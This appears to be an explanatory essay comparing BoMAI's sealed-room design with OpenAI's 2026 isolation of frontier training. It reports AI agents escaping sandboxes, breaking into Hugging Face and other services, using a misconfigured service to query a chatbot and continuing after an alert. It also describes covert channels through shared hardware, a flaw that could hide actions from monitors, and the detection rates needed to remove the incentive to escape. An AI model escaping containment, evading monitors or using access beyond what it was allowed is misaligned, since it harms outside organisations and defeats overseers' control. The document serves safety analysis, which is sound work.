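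The problem arises when the base policy is a learned prediction of what a trusted person would do. A cautious predictor gives some probability to actions the person would never take, because it can't be certain. Suppose it gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to an action the person would always refuse. If the agent takes that action, its divergence from the person is infinite, but its divergence from the predictor is only 6.9, which enough extra reward can outweigh. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, finds that the limit on the divergence would have to be fairly tight to keep an agent from getting close to the maximum reward.

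Cohen and colleagues accept that current systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, though their experiments on a language model suggest that the theory is relevant in practice. Their proposed replacement forbids anything the trusted person *might not* do, so the agent can't exploit the predictor's uncertainty. This work addresses the more common case in which nobody has sealed the agent in, and it doesn't refute the argument for the sealed room.

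### Which premises a network could meet

Developers who wanted a trained network to satisfy BoMAI's argument could guarantee some of its premises by design, but not all of them.

| Premise | Position for a trained network |
|---|---|
| No information leaves during an episode | Met by construction, if the room works |
| Rewards are final before the door opens | Met by construction, though the stored record remains |
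| Later episodes carry no weight | Met by the update rule, but selection between versions can undo it |
| The agent pursues the current episode's reward | Needs evidence |
| The agent predicts no gain from outside events | Needs evidence |

BoMAI satisfies the fourth premise by design, because its algorithm explicitly maximises predicted reward, but a neural network may have other aims. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model whose developers have given it a "character" may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. They also cite Richard Ngo's objection that a network trained myopically might still learn to plan ahead when it is used. Such a network could have aims outside the room even if isolation removed any reason for training to reinforce them.

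The last premise relies on BoMAI's penalty for world-models that use more memory. A network has no list of candidate world-models to penalise, so the eventual benignity theorem doesn't apply to it. Cohen and colleagues' informal reason to expect safety early is also weaker here, because it assumed that BoMAI would learn the door rule before it learned much about the world. A language model learns in the opposite order, since it is trained on text about banks, governments and computer security before it is placed in the room.

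Training inside the room would also be slow. If a network needed 100,000 ten-hour episodes, operators would have to spend a million hours on them, or about 500 years of full-time work. Developers would probably do most of the training elsewhere, with automatic graders, and bring the network into the room afterwards. It would then arrive with tendencies learned in an environment without physical isolation.

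Researchers could extend Krueger and colleagues' test to look for effects across episodes. They would train networks on a series of simulated episodes in which one kind of closing message lowers the current episode's mark by 0.1 but raises later marks through a simulated outside world. In a control group, the message would carry the same penalty but have no later effect. If the first group used the message more, the training process would be rewarding influence over later episodes. The test would have to include every stage at which developers choose between versions, because those choices could reward such influence even if the update rule alone did not.

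A second test could reuse the swap from the loan experiment. Researchers would give a network the same task twice, changing only what it reads about events after the episode, such as whether a technician will have access to the stored rewards. If the network expects to gain nothing from outside events, the change shouldn't systematically affect the quality or content of its proposal. The network fails the test if it offers a bribe only when the technician has access.

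Passing the test would be limited evidence. If none of 300 trials produced a bribe, the network could still attempt one in as many as 1% of episodes. It might also detect that it was being tested, or find a route that the researchers hadn't included. And a stronger network might fail even if a weak one passed, since in the news experiment the problem appeared only once the recommender performed well.

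## How isolated are the training runs of today's strongest models?

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it trains its most advanced ("frontier") models without access to the live internet. These models run code, browse the web and operate other software, so their actions can affect much more than BoMAI's, which only put text on a screen. OpenAI isolates the models mainly with software, and it adopted its current setup after agents escaped earlier ones.

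### From the July breach to the October restart

In July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the models ran without their usual safeguards because OpenAI expected them to stay in a sandbox, an isolated software environment for running code that might do damage. The models used a software vulnerability to get out, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

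OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and it checked each kind of work before letting it resume. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, and the company was rebuilding its network so that breaking into one program or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet.

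The same post described a wider monitoring system. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine what the model has done. The most urgent alerts go to staff. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

On 20 September, an agent escaped again while trying to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that when the agent's search tool found nothing useful, it got limited internet access through a misconfigured network service and questioned a public chatbot. The monitoring system detected this in under 15 minutes, and someone soon began investigating. But the automatic stop failed, and Forkast's *OpenAI Paused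 RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the run continued for two and a half hours after the alert. If this was the most urgent kind of alert, the run should have ended within about 45 minutes of the escape under the 30-minute rule.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, then resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the escape. It said it would not continue training the model that had escaped. Diario TI cites a Reuters report that, by late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents since the July breach.

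### Training on a stored copy of the web

OpenAI's 23 October post, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, describes an "offline world" that replaces the internet with a large collection of saved web pages, indexed so that models can search it without contacting the original sites. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents still have browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, but those tools have no connection to the live internet. Agents can communicate only with other authorised agents. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most evaluation.

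OpenAI was already using the offline world on 20 September. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI describes that day's escape as a way out of the offline world. The October announcement is therefore about a design that had failed once and that OpenAI had since repaired.

OpenAI now requires that it can always prevent a frontier model from getting "unauthorised, arbitrary access to the live internet", according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. This is demanding, because "always" means the boundary has to hold even against a model that keeps trying to get past it. But the requirement is weaker than the standard for BoMAI's room, because a model that could reach one outside service, or send a short message, might not have "arbitrary" access.

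Several barriers offer much less protection if a model can defeat them one at a time. Suppose a model faces three barriers, and each attempt on a barrier has a 1% chance of success. If the model had to get past all three in a single attempt, it would need a million attempts on average. If it can stay past each barrier while it works on the next, it needs only about 300, or 100 for each barrier. Monitoring is supposed to prevent this by ending the run after the first success. When the automatic stop fails, as it did in September, the model can keep working on the remaining barriers one by one.

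OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences to find weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming. The agents worked on isolated copies of OpenAI's infrastructure, with access to its code and configuration. Their goals included reaching an outside server and passing information between environments that were supposed to be separate. Diario TI cites a report that the campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and escaped from virtual machines, which are software imitations of complete computers. They also showed that virtual machines could exchange messages through shared hardware, without a network connection.

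OpenAI said the agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out routes that were difficult to use or that the monitors would have noticed, so the safety of the boundary depends partly on the monitors. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the repairs.

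Red-teaming is now part of how OpenAI decides whether a training run can go ahead. On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said it was still working towards this goal and acknowledged that matching those industries' rigour would be difficult. Less than a month later, it said it had made large-scale red-teaming part of "the safety cases we use", so it probably uses the term for something less rigorous than an aviation safety case.

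A safety case for BoMAI's room would list the physical signals that could leave it and argue that the walls block or mask them. Red-teaming tests the room through attempted escapes, which can reveal a flaw that nobody thought to list but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI's agents found fewer flaws as the campaign went on, which is encouraging, but the company expects future models to find flaws that are unknown today. OpenAI also runs these attacks with models it already has, while the model in training may become better at escaping than any of them.

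### Between a sandbox and a sealed room

"No internet access" can describe several degrees of isolation.

| Isolation | What it does | What the agent still shares or can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Software sandbox | Limits the files, tools and connections that a program can use | Usually the computer's operating system, and its hardware |
| Virtual machine | Gives the program an imitation computer with its own operating system | The real processor and memory, and the software that manages virtual machines |
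| Restricted network | Blocks all but approved connections | Every approved service |
| Air gap | Removes all connections to outside networks | People, portable drives, the power supply and physical signals |
| Shielded room | Blocks or masks physical signals as well | Anyone locked inside, and the outside world once the door opens |

A sandbox or virtual machine separates a program from the computer that runs it. The other three measures separate the computer from its surroundings. Developers can combine the two types. A virtual machine does not by itself block access to the internet.

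OpenAI combines sandboxes, virtual machines and a restricted network. It also checks the identity of users and programs, filters traffic, divides its internal network into sections and tries to stop dangerous runs automatically. But it has not built an air gap, and after the July breach it kept some outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication. According to OpenAI, quoted in Business Standard, its red-teaming agents found vulnerabilities "in almost every one of these services" and gained limited forms of internet access through them. OpenAI has since patched software and tightened the network restrictions, but it says that running and monitoring experiments still requires some outside connections.

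Some of these connections exist to make training safer. People outside the data centre need information about the agent to notice an escape and stop it. Hardware that lets data travel in only one direction could carry logs and metrics out without letting anything back in. By BoMAI's argument about incentives, blocking either direction is enough in principle, although an agent might still use the outgoing data to attack the computer that receives it. Authentication and commands to stop the run are harder to handle this way because both need data to come in.

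Even a slow network connection is far faster than the leaks that concerned BoMAI's designers. An agent with a connection of 1,000 bits per second could exchange 9 million bits, or about a megabyte of text, in the two and a half hours that the September run continued. At the 104 bits an hour calculated earlier for vibrations in the room's support, it could send 260 bits, or 32 characters, in the same time.

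Anthropic has also restricted internet access for its newest models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) dates the start of the restrictions to two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, or about 9 October. The New Indian Express's *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* links them to incidents in which AI systems accessed outside computers while pursuing their tasks. "Restricting" access could mean anything from filtering websites to removing the connection, so Anthropic's training is hard to place in the table.

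### The cost of an air gap

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, whether in Iowa or elsewhere. According to InfoCom, he also doubted that the safety gain would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. Such a company would slow its own research while its rivals carried on as before.

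An anonymous OpenAI security engineer described the practical difficulty of isolation in September, after receiving many comments asking why the company didn't just unplug its models. Training uses many tools and resources, and thousands of researchers build, change and test its environments. With an air gap, somebody would have to check each change and then carry it across. Still, the engineer called sandboxing a tractable problem, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

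Adler's point about staffing is strongest if researchers can reach the computers only from inside the data centre. A company could instead link its offices and data centres through a private network with no route to the internet, as governments do for classified work. Researchers would need a separate computer for everything else, and every office on the network would need the same protection as the data centre. This would still be expensive, but fewer people would have to move near the data centre.

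Weaker isolation also takes money and computing power. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitored, and said that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays". An air gap would not remove the need for monitoring, but it would remove the connected services in which the red-teaming agents found so many flaws. The developer pays for an air gap, but a failure of weaker isolation also harms others. Hugging Face and the other organisations whose systems the agents entered had no say in how securely OpenAI trained its models. A developer that considers only its own expenses and losses will therefore choose less isolation than those organisations would want.

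An air gap would not stop agents on the same processor from exchanging messages, or keep out infected USB drives. It would also protect the outside world only while the model stays on the isolated computer, and OpenAI intends many of its models to power agents that browse the web and use apps for customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, still treated sandboxed environments as the way to contain models during research. For models already in use within the company, it relied on alignment tests and close monitoring of their behaviour. According to the October post, models in development get stricter treatment because they may not have finished their safety training.

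### How this differs from BoMAI's room

| | BoMAI | OpenAI's frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Who is inside | An operator, who reads the agent's text and enters rewards | Agents and their tools, with researchers working from elsewhere |
| What the agent can do | Display text of limited length | Run code and use browsers and other software |
| What ends an episode | Reaching the last timestep or the time limit, or the operator opening the door | Finishing the task, or a stop by staff or the monitoring system |
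| Hardware | One computer that runs only BoMAI | Virtual machines that can share hardware |
| Outside connections | None during an episode | Some, for metrics, logging and authentication |
| Purpose of the isolation | To leave the agent nothing to gain outside | To stop the agent from getting out |

With no operator inside, nobody has to spend ten hours reading persuasive text in a locked room. But in BoMAI's terms, the researchers who follow a run from elsewhere are part of the outside world. They can read an agent's output and then change its task, tools or scoring program while the run continues, which BoMAI's design prevents by locking the operator in.

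Shared hardware matters more in OpenAI's training than it would for BoMAI. OpenAI responded by adding checks that detect when models try to collaborate. Giving each agent its own computer would solve the problem more directly, but developers share hardware so they can run many more agents at once.

The two designs differ most in what happens to the reward when isolation fails. BoMAI's door rule cuts off the remaining rewards. In OpenAI's September incident, the agent stayed in its training run for hours after reaching the chatbot. Unless OpenAI discarded the result, an answer from outside could have earned the agent a reward.

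A developer could imitate the door rule by giving a reward of 0 to any agent that leaves its environment. Unlike BoMAI's rule, this would depend on noticing the escape. Suppose honest work earns an average of 0.2 on a hard task, an answer from outside earns 1, and an agent that the monitors catch gets 0. If the monitors catch a fraction $d$ of escapes, escaping is worth more than honest work when

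$$1 - d > 0.2, \quad \text{that is, when } d < 0.8.$$

The monitors therefore have to catch at least 80% of escapes to remove the incentive. On an easier task where honest work earns 0.9, catching 10% is enough. Training against the monitors could also teach a network to avoid detection, which would lower $d$ over time.

OpenAI uses training to try to change what its models are inclined to do. Its August post lists alignment separately from security, and describes improving the models that assign rewards so that they discourage unsafe behaviour. The isolation is a safeguard in case that training fails or is incomplete.

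### Why the agents went outside

According to press accounts that InfoCom summarises, the agents in several of the 2026 incidents broke into outside systems to look for answers that would help them finish their training tasks. BoMAI's causal graph excludes such outside help. Making these agents myopic would not have helped, because the benefit came before the task ended.

The September escape also resembles the earlier example of a leaky room with a strict operator, where the leak was worth using because honest work earned little reward. Once the search tool had found nothing useful, the agent had little to lose by looking elsewhere. OpenAI's offline world could reduce this incentive as well as blocking the way out. If the saved pages contain the answer, an agent has less to gain from the live web. If they don't, the task rewards finding a way out. Developers could therefore make escapes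 less attractive by removing tasks that can't be answered from the saved pages.

The incidents are strong evidence that current software isolation can fail against capable agents. They are weaker evidence about how often an agent in ordinary training would try to leave. The July models were taking a test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks, without their usual safeguards. The red-teaming agents had instructions to escape, so their success is little evidence that they would try without being told to. The frequency is also uncertain because no one can count the escapes that the monitors missed.

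None of this tests the argument for the sealed room, because the agents always had some connection through which help could come in from outside. Their behaviour fits the claim that such a connection creates a motive to use it. But the case for BoMAI depends on the motive disappearing when nothing from outside can affect the reward, and their behaviour doesn't establish that. A neural network might keep looking for a way out from habit, because doing so often worked in earlier training.

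Developers could investigate this without building a room. They could give agents the same unanswerable question in two simulated environments, each with an apparent route to the internet. In the first, the agent could use the route and then submit its answer. In the second, the computer would record the final answer and its reward before the route opened, and the agent would know this. An agent that used the route equally often in both would be a poor candidate for BoMAI's kind of isolation, because containing it would still require a barrier it couldn't break through.
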